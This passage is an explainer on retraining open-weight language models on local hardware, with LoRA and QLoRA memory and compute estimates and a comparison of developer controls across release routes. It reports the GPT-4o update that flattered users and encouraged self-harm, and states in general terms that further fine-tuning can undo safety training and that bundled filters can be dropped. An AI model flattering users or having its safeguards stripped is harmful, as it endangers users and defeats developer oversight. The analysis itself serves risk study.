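# Retraining AI models on local hardware, and control over them after release

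## What transfer learning is, and how models leave their developers

Transfer learning is a set of machine learning methods for reusing what a neural network learned on one task, so that it can learn another with less data and computing. For language models, this nearly always means fine-tuning. A developer first trains a network on a huge, general body of text, and then the developer or someone else trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can fine-tune it on their own machines. Local retraining is fine-tuning on hardware that the original developer neither runs nor monitors.

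A clinic might want a language model to turn its doctors' shorthand notes into letters that patients can read. It cannot afford to train one from scratch, and it would rather not send patient records to an outside company. Retraining an existing model on its own hardware would solve both problems. The same method would work equally well for someone with worse intentions, so it matters what retraining can change, what it costs, and who holds the weights.

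### Weights, and one step of training

A language model computes its output through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Large models have billions of weights, which start out random and are then adjusted by training rather than set by hand.

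The usual procedure is gradient descent. A program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the network gave the right answer a low probability. The program then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, write the step like this:

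θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights at once, t counts the steps, J is the loss, ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. For example, a toy network with a single weight of 2 multiplies its input by 2. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 5, the squared error is 9 and its slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight from 2 to 2.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76.

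Suppose one of the clinic's notes reads "pt c/o SOB" and the doctor's letter says that the patient was short of breath. If the model gave the word "short" a probability of 2% at that point in the letter, one training step changes its weights very slightly, making "short" a bit more likely next time. After enough steps on enough letters, the model can interpret the shorthand.

Every later stage of training applies this same step to all or some of the same weights, and nothing marks a weight as belonging to a particular stage.

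### Why the first training run is expensive and later ones are cheap

The first run, pretraining, gives a model its general knowledge. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports how long pretraining and fine-tuning took for a language model of the same name, which Google released. The larger version has 340 million weights. Pretraining it took a million steps, about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, and ran for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (machines that Google rents out for this sort of work). Fine-tuning the finished model for any of the tasks in the paper took at most an hour on one such machine, so pretraining used more than 1,500 times as much machine time.

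A fine-tuning step that adjusts every weight takes no less computation than a pretraining step on the same amount of text, but fine-tuning needs far fewer steps. The smallest task that Devlin and colleagues report had 2,500 examples, so three passes in batches of 32 come to roughly 235 steps, compared with a million in pretraining. So few are enough because the network has already learned grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge. The clinic only has to teach it abbreviations and a tone of voice.

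(Cheap does not mean reliable. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger model on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. At an hour or less per attempt, that is an easy price to pay.)

OpenAI made the same point in 2018, when it presented the model now known as GPT-1. Pretraining had taken a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs), which OpenAI listed as a drawback of the approach. But it noted that this step "only has to be done once", and it was releasing the model so that others could skip it. Anyone who downloads a released model's weights can build on training that the developer has already paid for.

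### From letter grids to language models

Transfer learning is much older than the computing that made it useful. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer learning in neural networks in 1976, but it appeared in Croatian in the proceedings of a symposium at Bled, Slovenia, and remained unknown for a long time. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) reviews that work and the experiments that followed it. The network had to recognise letters on a grid of 7 by 5 points. An untrained network needed 12 lessons to tell E, F and T apart, largely because E and F overlap so much, but a network that had already learned A, B and T needed only three. Earlier learning could also slow the network down. After training on E and F, it needed eight lessons to learn A and B, while an untrained network needed two. Researchers now call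 these effects positive and negative transfer.

A larger test in 1980–81 used the full alphabet as displayed on a computer terminal. The network needed 395 trials (lessons and tests combined) when it started untrained, and 178 when it had first learned another terminal's alphabet. Earlier training therefore more than halved the number of trials, but this was a very easy case because at most ten of the 26 letters differed between the two terminals at that resolution.

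After interest in neural networks revived in 1986, other researchers came up with the idea again. In the early 1990s, Pratt's *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* reused the weights of a network trained on a related problem, rescaling them according to how useful they seemed for the new problem. The resulting networks learned significantly faster than networks with random starting weights.

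In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured, layer by layer, which parts of a network carry over to a new task. They split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them so that training could not change them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the categories in B. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, because they detect edges and blobs of colour, which any photograph contains. Layer three did slightly worse, and layers four to seven did clearly worse.

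Part of that loss occurred even without a change of task. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers from network B and retrained the rest on B, and performance still dropped when the split fell in the middle of the network. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another during the original training, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that fit. The drop disappeared when the copied layers were retrained too. Networks that started from A and then trained in full on B even beat networks trained on B alone, by 1.6 percentage points on average, so the effects of training on A persisted through 450,000 steps of retraining on a large dataset.

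Transfer learning took longer to work for language. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had needed millions of documents from the target field, or had run into "catastrophic forgetting", where the new training wipes out the old knowledge. Howard and Ruder argued that the idea was sound but the training methods were poor. They pretrained a model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it gently. Each layer learned at a rate 2.6 times lower than the layer above it, and in the last stage they unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the top. With 100 labelled film reviews, the model matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

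Later the same year, OpenAI's model and BERT applied the same recipe to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. From then on, one general model could serve as the base for any number of specialised ones.

### What a retrainer can change, and from what signal

The clinic has two separate choices to make. One is which weights to train.

It can train only a new final layer and freeze everything below. This works for sorting, such as marking notes as urgent or routine, but it will not make the model write better letters. On top of the larger BERT, such a layer has 2,048 weights (two labels times 1,024 inputs), compared with 340 million in the model underneath. With little data, freezing also guards against overfitting, where a network memorises its examples and learns nothing general.

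It can train all the weights, as Devlin and colleagues did with BERT. This gives the most freedom and takes the most memory.

The clinic can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights placed beside the original ones, which stay frozen. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), cuts memory use enough for training to run on modest hardware. The resulting file is small and works only with the base model, but the clinic can share it separately.

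The clinic also has to choose what the network learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the clinic collects notes paired with the letters doctors wrote from them, and training raises the probability of those letters. In reinforcement learning, the network writes several letters for the same note, and a doctor or a program scores them, perhaps by checking that each letter includes every drug and dose in the note. Training then makes letters like the high-scoring ones more likely. The clinic only has to recognise a good letter and doesn't have to supply one. However, reinforcement learning usually takes more computing, because the network has to write text at every round, and it goes wrong if the scoring is careless, since a letter can list every drug and still be unreadable. Both methods work with full retraining or with an adapter.

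Developers use both signals for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as the developer intends. A model's safeguards therefore come from the same kind of step that the clinic is about to run, and further steps can undo them.

### What a developer can do while it hosts a model

Many developers never release their models' weights. They keep the model on servers they control, and users send text in and get text back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls this gives a developer and how release removes them. The developer can check who its customers are, monitor what they do, and run filters that block harmful requests or answers. It can enforce a usage policy, suspending accounts as a last resort. If a fault turns up later, it can patch or withdraw the model.

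Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, differ most from closed models in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in the same way. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

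Filters have a similar weakness. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is useful to an honest user such as the clinic. But anyone who doesn't want the filter can leave it out, because it is a separate program and the model runs without it.

### Four ways weights reach other people

Open release is the simplest way for a model to leave its developer. The developer publishes the weights, often with a licence that sets conditions, but has no technical means of enforcing those conditions.

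Weights also ship inside devices, because a dictation recorder or phone that runs a model offline has to contain that model. The maker can encrypt the file and lock the device so that, as long as the lock isn't broken, the owner can use the model but not read or retrain it.

In a licensed installation, the developer puts the model on a customer's own machines under contract. A hospital group might insist on this so that patient records never leave the building. The developer knows who has the weights and can sue over misuse if it learns of it.

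Finally, weights can leak or be stolen. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this could not remove copies saved on private disks.

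LLaMA was at first close to a licensed installation, shared with vetted recipients who had accepted terms, but a single leaked copy made it effectively public. Locked devices carry the same risk, because one person who extracts the weights can publish them for everyone.

How much each route removes depends mostly on who runs the machine:

| Control | Open release | Inside a device | Licensed installation | Leak or theft |
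|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Gone | Only if the device reports back | Only if the customer shares its logs | Gone |
| Filter requests and answers | Holder can remove the filter | Works while the lock holds | Customer keeps the filter if it honours the contract | Gone |
| Suspend a user | Gone | Possible if the device checks in with the maker | Developer can end the licence, but needs the customer or a court to enforce it | Gone |
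| Patch the model | New version only; old copies keep working | Works while the device accepts updates | Customer has to install the patch | Gone |
| Withdraw the model | Gone | Possible through an update, if the lock holds | Contract can require deletion, which is hard to verify | Gone |

The last column describes the stolen copy. A developer that also hosts the model keeps all its controls over the hosted version, though they are less useful once users can get the model elsewhere.

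The two middle columns contain many conditions because both the controls there and retraining depend on somebody's cooperation or on a lock. A customer with readable weights on its own server can retrain them whatever the contract says, and the developer may never find out.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

A developer can let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights. The clinic uploads its notes and letters, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the clinic then sends new notes to its private version of the model. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job, or test the result before anyone uses it. It can also filter and monitor the tuned model as it does any other. Misuse is still possible, and Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have used such services too to train harmful behaviour into models. But the developer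 has the training data, the weights and the customer's name, none of which it has when a customer retrains a model locally.

Fine-tuning through a developer's service makes the clinic dependent on that developer and requires it to send out the records it wanted to keep. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's schedule for retiring products, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, and each tuned model will keep running only until OpenAI retires the model underneath it. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that business customers can still buy managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. OpenAI's changes would not affect a clinic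 that had retrained an open-weight model on its own server.

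## Calculation: how much memory and computing local retraining needs

If the clinic retrains an open-weight model on its own server, too little memory will stop the run from starting, while more arithmetic operations will only make it longer. The clinic can estimate the memory and the number of operations with a pocket calculator, from the number of weights in the model and the amount of training text.

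Suppose the clinic picks a model with 8 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and trains it on 10 million tokens. If a note and its letter total 500 tokens, that is one pass over 20,000 pairs or four passes over 5,000.

### Six operations per weight per token

Researchers count training work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. (Laws that set thresholds for training computing use the same unit.) The usual rule for estimating the total comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

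C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes, repeats included.

The 6 is the sum of three equal parts. The first comes from the forward pass, in which a weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, y = Wx. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this pass takes 2 FLOP per weight for every token. The program then works backwards through the layers to find the slopes of the loss. At each layer it already has ȳ, the slope for every number in y, and must calculate two more results. One is x̄, the slope for every number in x, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. The other is W̄, the slope for every weight, which the program uses to change W.

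| Step | Operation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | y = Wx | 2N |
| Pass slopes to the layer below | x̄ = Wᵀȳ | 2N |
| Find the slope for each weight | W̄ = ȳxᵀ | 2N |

For the clinic's model, 6 × 8 billion × 10 million makes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The rule omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, because those comparisons multiply activations together and involve no weights. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, gives the extra computation as 6SdL FLOP per token, for a text of S tokens and a network of width d with L layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With texts of about 1,000 tokens, attention adds less than 2%, so the clinic can ignore it. With texts of 128,000 tokens, it would take about twice as much computation as everything else together.

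A good gaming card can sustain 50 trillion FLOP per second, which would finish the clinic's run in 2 hours and 40 minutes. That speed is a cautious assumption. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, Yang and Wen (2026) timed a 14-billion-weight model on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Their timings for the backward pass work out to more than 100 trillion FLOP per second.

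### Where 128 gigabytes go

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so the clinic's model is a 16 GB file. Running it takes little more memory than that. Training all of it takes about eight times as much, and Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, explain why with an item-by-item count:

| What the program keeps for each weight | Bytes | For 8 billion weights |
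|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| Its slope, in 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| A running average of its recent slopes | 4 | 32 GB |
| A running average of their squares | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The two averages are part of Adam, the method most people use to turn slopes into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its latest slope. Adam moves it by roughly η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is the average slope and v is the average squared slope. A weight therefore moves by nearly η if its slope keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping.

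The 32-bit copy keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. In the common 16-bit format, bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore gives 1 after rounding, and the weight would still be 1 after a thousand such training steps.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte count, but *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version that keeps Adam's averages in 16 bits and needs only 10 bytes per weight. Another version also drops the 32-bit copy and needs 8. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small changes on average. With these versions, the clinic's model would need 64 to 80 GB, still far more than the 32 GB on the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's largest gaming card in 2025.

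These counts leave out activations, the numbers each layer computes in the forward pass. The program needs x again to calculate W̄ = ȳxᵀ, so it must keep every layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer. The memory this takes grows with the number of layers, the width of the network and the number of tokens in a batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Its weights, slopes and optimiser values take 24 GB, and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens adds some 60 GB of activations.

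The standard remedy is to save activations at only a few points and recalculate the others from the nearest saved point when the backward pass needs them. For GPT-2 this cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but takes 33% more computing, because a second forward pass adds 2ND to the 6ND of the original rule. The clinic can also save memory by training on one or two letters at a time and adding up the slopes from several of these small batches before changing any weights.

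The last layer can also use a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 gives a score to each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position in the text. For eight texts of 1,024 tokens, those scores take up 4.2 GB at 32 bits each. Yang and Wen point out that the scores can take more memory than all the earlier activations combined. Their program avoids most of this memory use by calculating the loss in small chunks.

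### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess about fine-tuning: that it changes each weight matrix in only a few independent directions. If so, there is no need to train every number in the matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and uses this one in its place:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The retrainer chooses the rank r, which is a small number such as 16. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but the program builds it from only r × (d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

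At the start, A is random and B is all zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes both A and B. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains that dividing α by r makes the best learning rate nearly independent of the rank, so the retrainer doesn't have to search for a new learning rate each time the rank changes.

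Llama 3.1 8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers. Their rows and columns add up to 81,920 per layer, so a rank-16 adapter on all of them has 16 × 81,920 × 32 weights, or about 42 million, which is half a percent of the model. Training these weights at 16 bytes each takes about 0.7 GB. The frozen weights need no gradients, running averages or high-precision copies, so they stay at 2 bytes each. The total before activations therefore falls from 128 GB for full retraining to just under 17 GB.

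A larger rank takes more memory to train. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.7 billion adapter weights for the same model at rank 256, and training them would take 11 GB. The rank the clinic needs depends on how much the model has to learn. As a very rough guide, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter weights as tokens the model must learn to write. By that measure, rank 16 provides more than enough adapter weights for 10 million tokens.

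At 16 bits per weight, the finished adapter is a file of about 84 MB, small enough to send in a chat message on many services. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take 35 TB as full models but 354 GB as one shared model with a hundred adapters.

The retrainer can also add the product BA to W permanently. The result has the same shape and size as the original and runs at the same speed. Someone who receives only the merged file can't tell from its format that anyone has retrained the model.

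LoRA reduces computing too, though by less. The program still has to compute y and x̄ for every frozen matrix, but it no longer computes W̄, which was a third of the work. What remains is about 4ND, plus a little for A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, a formula from Thinking Machines Lab gives 67.4% of the computing that full retraining needs. Hu and colleagues measured a smaller gain on GPT-3. LoRA raised the speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics processor, so each token took 25% less time, compared with the 33% expected from the count of operations.

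The clinic's run therefore needs 4 × 8 billion × 10 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes a little under two hours at 50 trillion per second. (If the program recalculates activations, the extra forward pass brings the time back to 2 hours and 40 minutes.) Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens needs 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about two million times as much, and would take the same card about 450 years. A government could plausibly find pretraining runs by looking for the data centres they need, but from outside the building, an evening of retraining on one card is hard to distinguish from an evening of video games.

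### Four bits per weight

With LoRA, nearly all of the remaining memory holds frozen weights. Since training never changes them, storing them imprecisely matters less. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combined LoRA with 4-bit quantisation, which leaves only 16 possible values for a stored weight.

The program splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest weight, ignoring signs, so that every number lies between −1 and 1. It then replaces each number with the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores only which level that was. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25. The nearest level is 0.246, so when the program needs the weight again, it multiplies 0.246 by 0.08 and gets 0.0197.

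Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues space the levels more closely there. Each block also needs its own scale, which is 0.08 in the example. Storing the scale as a 32-bit number would add half a bit per weight, but they quantise the scales too, which reduces the addition to 0.127 bits. The total is about 4.13 bits per weight, so the clinic's model takes 4.1 GB.

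During training, the program converts each frozen matrix back to 16 bits whenever it needs to multiply with it. The slopes pass through the frozen matrix, but only A and B change, and those stay in 16 bits. If a long text briefly needs more memory than the graphics card has, the program moves Adam's averages into the computer's ordinary memory until there is room again.

According to Dettmers and colleagues, this cut the memory for fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA from over 780 GB to under 48 GB. The 780 GB figure works out to 12 bytes per weight, less than the usual 16. They fine-tuned the model in 24 hours on a single professional card, and a 33-billion-weight version in under 12 hours on a consumer card.

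The same paper also breaks down memory use for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, trained on one text at a time. The 4-bit model took 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB. Gradients for the layers' inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB when intermediate values were recalculated instead of stored. Shrinking the adapter would save almost no memory, so reducing the batch size or choosing a smaller model would help more.

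### The estimates against published figures

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, publishes what it calls the absolute minimum memory for models of various sizes. Spheron, which rents out graphics cards, gives figures for training on one 512-token text at a time. The table compares both sets of figures with the calculated ones, which leave out adapters and activations.

| Model size and method | Arithmetic | Unsloth | Spheron |
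|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, full | 128 GB | – | 88 GB |
| 8 billion, LoRA | 16 GB | 22 GB | 20 GB |
| 8 billion, 4-bit LoRA | 4 GB | 6 GB | 8 GB |
| 32 billion, full | 512 GB | – | 394 GB |
| 32 billion, LoRA | 64 GB | 76 GB | 76 GB |
| 32 billion, 4-bit LoRA | 16 GB | 26 GB | 28 GB |
| 70 billion, full | 1,120 GB | – | 860 GB |
| 70 billion, LoRA | 140 GB | 164 GB | 159 GB |
| 70 billion, 4-bit LoRA | 35 GB | 41 GB | 52 GB |

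For LoRA, the published figures are always higher than the calculated ones, by 14 to 38% with 16-bit weights and up to double with 4-bit weights. This is expected, because real runs also need memory for adapters, activations and working space. For full fine-tuning, Spheron's figures are lower than the calculated ones, at 11 or 12 bytes per weight, presumably because Spheron assumes a more compact way of storing Adam's values. Yang and Wen, who use the 16-byte count, estimate that a model with 8 billion weights needs over 128 GB.

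Measured retraining runs can use much more memory than the calculated minimum. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, from FinLoRA, a project that adapts models to financial tasks, reports 30.9 GB for Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights and 8.25 GB with 4-bit weights. The adapter in those runs had only 2.36 million weights, so it can't account for the extra memory. A cautious buyer would double the calculated figure.

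Even double the 4-bit figure for the clinic's model fits on a 12 GB card, which many gaming PCs have. A 32 GB RTX 5090 has room for much larger models. NVIDIA says a single card of that generation can fine-tune models of up to 40 billion weights. Unsloth's minimum for that size is 30 GB, which leaves little to spare. Models of 70 billion weights need a professional card or two gaming cards.

The clinic can rent a card instead of buying one. Spheron's 2026 guide lists an RTX 5090 at $0.78 an hour, so the two-hour run costs about $1.40, or $2.10 with recalculated activations. This is one vendor's price and it will change, but even at ten times the rate the run would cost only about $14 to $21. A rented card still counts as local hardware, since the model's developer has no access to it.

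### Changing every weight on a home PC

Yang and Wen built a system for full fine-tuning on a single graphics card. It uses the computer's main memory, which is slower than the card's but much cheaper to extend. They note that consumer PCs can now hold up to 256 GB of main memory.

The graphics card holds only a few layers at a time. After computing a layer's gradients, it sends them to main memory, where the CPU uses Adam to update that layer. Meanwhile, the card computes the gradients for the layer below and loads the next one. With a large enough batch, the card spends long enough on each layer for the CPU to finish its updates without holding up the card.

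Main memory then has to hold the 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two averages, which take 12 bytes per weight, or 96 GB for the clinic's model. That agrees with Yang and Wen's claim that a PC with 128 GB of memory and an RTX 4080 can fine-tune all of Llama 3.1 8B. With 256 GB and an RTX 4090, they report fine-tuning models of up to 24 billion weights at over 95% of the card's peak speed. Storing some of the values on solid-state drives raises the limit to 90 billion weights, and moving everything the system allows onto the drives slows training by 30 to 50%.

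The developers took these measurements themselves, using synthetic text, and measured speed and memory use but not the quality of the resulting models. But the method computes the same changes as ordinary fine-tuning, so there is little reason to expect worse results. Someone who finds LoRA too limited can buy more memory and change every weight of a small model at home.

### A model with a trillion weights

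The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights or more, and nearly all are mixtures of experts. In these models, parts of each layer consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active for each token.

The amount of computing depends on the number of active weights, because the others are not used in the multiplication. LoRA training on ten million tokens requires 4 FLOP × 50 billion active weights × 10 million tokens = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 50 trillion FLOP per second, that takes 11 hours, about six times as long as the clinic's run, although the model is 125 times as large.

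The memory needed depends on all the weights, because the next token might be routed to any expert. Stored at 4 bits each, they take 500 GB. Sixteen RTX 5090s have 512 GB in total, which would leave almost no room for the adapter and activations. At Spheron's price, renting sixteen cards for 11 hours costs about $140. Connecting them is harder, since an ordinary PC has room for only one or two.

Adapters also get much larger if they cover every expert. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen3 family. The adapter for the 30.5-billion-weight model had 2.6 billion weights, or 8.4% of the total. At 16 bytes per weight, it would need 42 GB, nearly three times what the frozen model would take in 4 bits. For the 79.7-billion-weight model, the adapter's share was 11.2%. At a share of 10%, an adapter for the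 trillion-weight model would need 1.6 terabytes. An adapter's memory falls in proportion to its rank, and Thinking Machines Lab divided the rank by the number of experts active at once, which was eight in its experiment. Dividing by eight here would reduce the 1.6 terabytes to about 200 GB.

Main memory can help here too. *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how to use it for running such models. Each expert works on only a small share of the tokens, so ordinary processors with plenty of memory can handle the experts, while graphics cards handle the parts that every token passes through. The KTransformers software project, which developed this method, has extended it to training. The project says that LoRA on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, needs 70 GB of memory on graphics cards and 1.3 terabytes of main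 memory, which is almost exactly 2 bytes per weight. In its technical notes, it says that two to four RTX 4090s are enough with sufficient main memory, and that it adapted models to a style of dialogue and to medical questions within hours.

A machine with 1.3 terabytes of memory is a server, since a consumer PC can hold at most 256 GB. The biggest models are therefore too large to retrain on a home PC. But a university department or a mid-sized company could own such a server, and almost anyone could rent one, so the models' size does not limit retraining to AI companies.

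Full fine-tuning of a trillion weights, at 16 bytes per weight, needs 16 terabytes of memory before activations, which would fill 200 professional cards with 80 GB each. Applied Compute, a company that sells this service for the open-weight model Kimi K3, says it had to rebuild parts of its software because the job put "an extraordinary amount of stress" on its training, communication and storage systems. The company has an interest in making the work sound hard, but the memory requirement also suggests that it is.

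### What the arithmetic leaves out

Preparing training examples can easily take longer than training on them. NVIDIA suggests 100 to 1,000 pairs for LoRA, far fewer than the clinic's 20,000. Three passes over 1,000 pairs would take the card about 16 minutes, but a doctor who spent three minutes checking each pair would need 50 hours. The checking may still be worth the time, since Dettmers and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on 9,000 well-chosen examples did better than one trained on 450,000 from a different collection.

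Fine-tuning a model takes much less skill than it used to. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, includes a complete fine-tuning script of about twenty lines, and anyone who can copy and edit it can start a run. Knowing whether the run worked, and what to change if it didn't, takes more experience. For example, LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines Lab says people often use the full fine-tuning rate and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

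Failed runs add to the cost, but each run costs very little. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested 80 combinations of data and LoRA settings on one model. If the clinic did the same with its two-hour run, it would need about six days on one card, which would cost $110 at Spheron's price. A small clinic is unlikely to try that many, and most people start from settings that others have published.

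Reinforcement learning increases the computing needed far more, because the model has to generate its own training text. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab had a model generate 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, or about 320,000 answers in total. Suppose the clinic's model generated that many answers, each 1,000 tokens long. Generating them takes 2ND FLOP and LoRA training takes another 4ND, so the total is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 48 times as much as the clinic's run. At 50 trillion FLOP per second, that takes three and a half days.

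In practice the training would probably take longer. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the card has to fetch all the active weights from its memory. Unless the model writes many answers at once, the card spends much of its time waiting for data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million answers, about 17 times as many as in the maths experiment. The adapter can be tiny, since each answer yields only one score to learn from. Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter was enough.

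## Experiments on how well cheap retraining works

The clinic's two-hour run would use a few thousand letters to train a number of weights equal to about half a percent of the model's total. How much the model can learn in such a small run depends largely on its earlier training. Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 measured how much that training contributed.

### How few numbers a task needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the smallest set of trainable numbers that could teach a pretrained network a task. They froze the network and trained only a short list of numbers, z. A fixed random rule, P, spread those numbers over all the weights:

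θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. If z has 200 numbers, training can move the weights in only 200 directions out of hundreds of millions, and those directions are random.

They then searched for the shortest list of numbers that gave 90% of the score the network reached when training changed every weight. The length of that list is the task's intrinsic dimension. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, a task with about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second.

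The 90% threshold is lenient. If full training gets 85% of answers right, training 207 numbers only has to reach 76.5%, and guessing would get at least half of these yes-or-no questions right. Training 207 numbers is therefore less accurate than training all 355 million, but it achieves most of the accuracy, which suggests that the pretrained weights already contain most of what the task needs.

Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. This dimension kept falling, although pretraining never used examples from those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, though this comparison used existing models that differed in more than size. Hu and colleagues drew on these findings when they guessed that LoRA could work.

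### Pretraining counted as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained models of many sizes on Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had already learned from ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from a random start. One formula fitted the results:

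T = k · Fᵅ · Nᵝ

T is the amount of extra data that pretraining was worth, F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of weights. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives a T of about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. (The measured curve for this model gives roughly 1,000 times. The formula covers models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, so it can easily be off by a factor of two for any one of them.)

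Because α is small, ten times as much Python raises T by only about half. Pretraining is then worth about 70 times the fine-tuning data instead of nearly 500. Ten times as many weights raise T by a factor of 2.4. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, T in this example rises to about 550 million characters.

The formula holds only while fine-tuning data are scarce. When there was plenty of Python to fine-tune on, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models that started from random weights, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. This resembles the negative transfer that Bozinovski saw with letter grids. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python and did not tune their settings for fine-tuning, so the clinic can't use their constants for the clinic's letters.

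*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula that includes the amount of pretraining:

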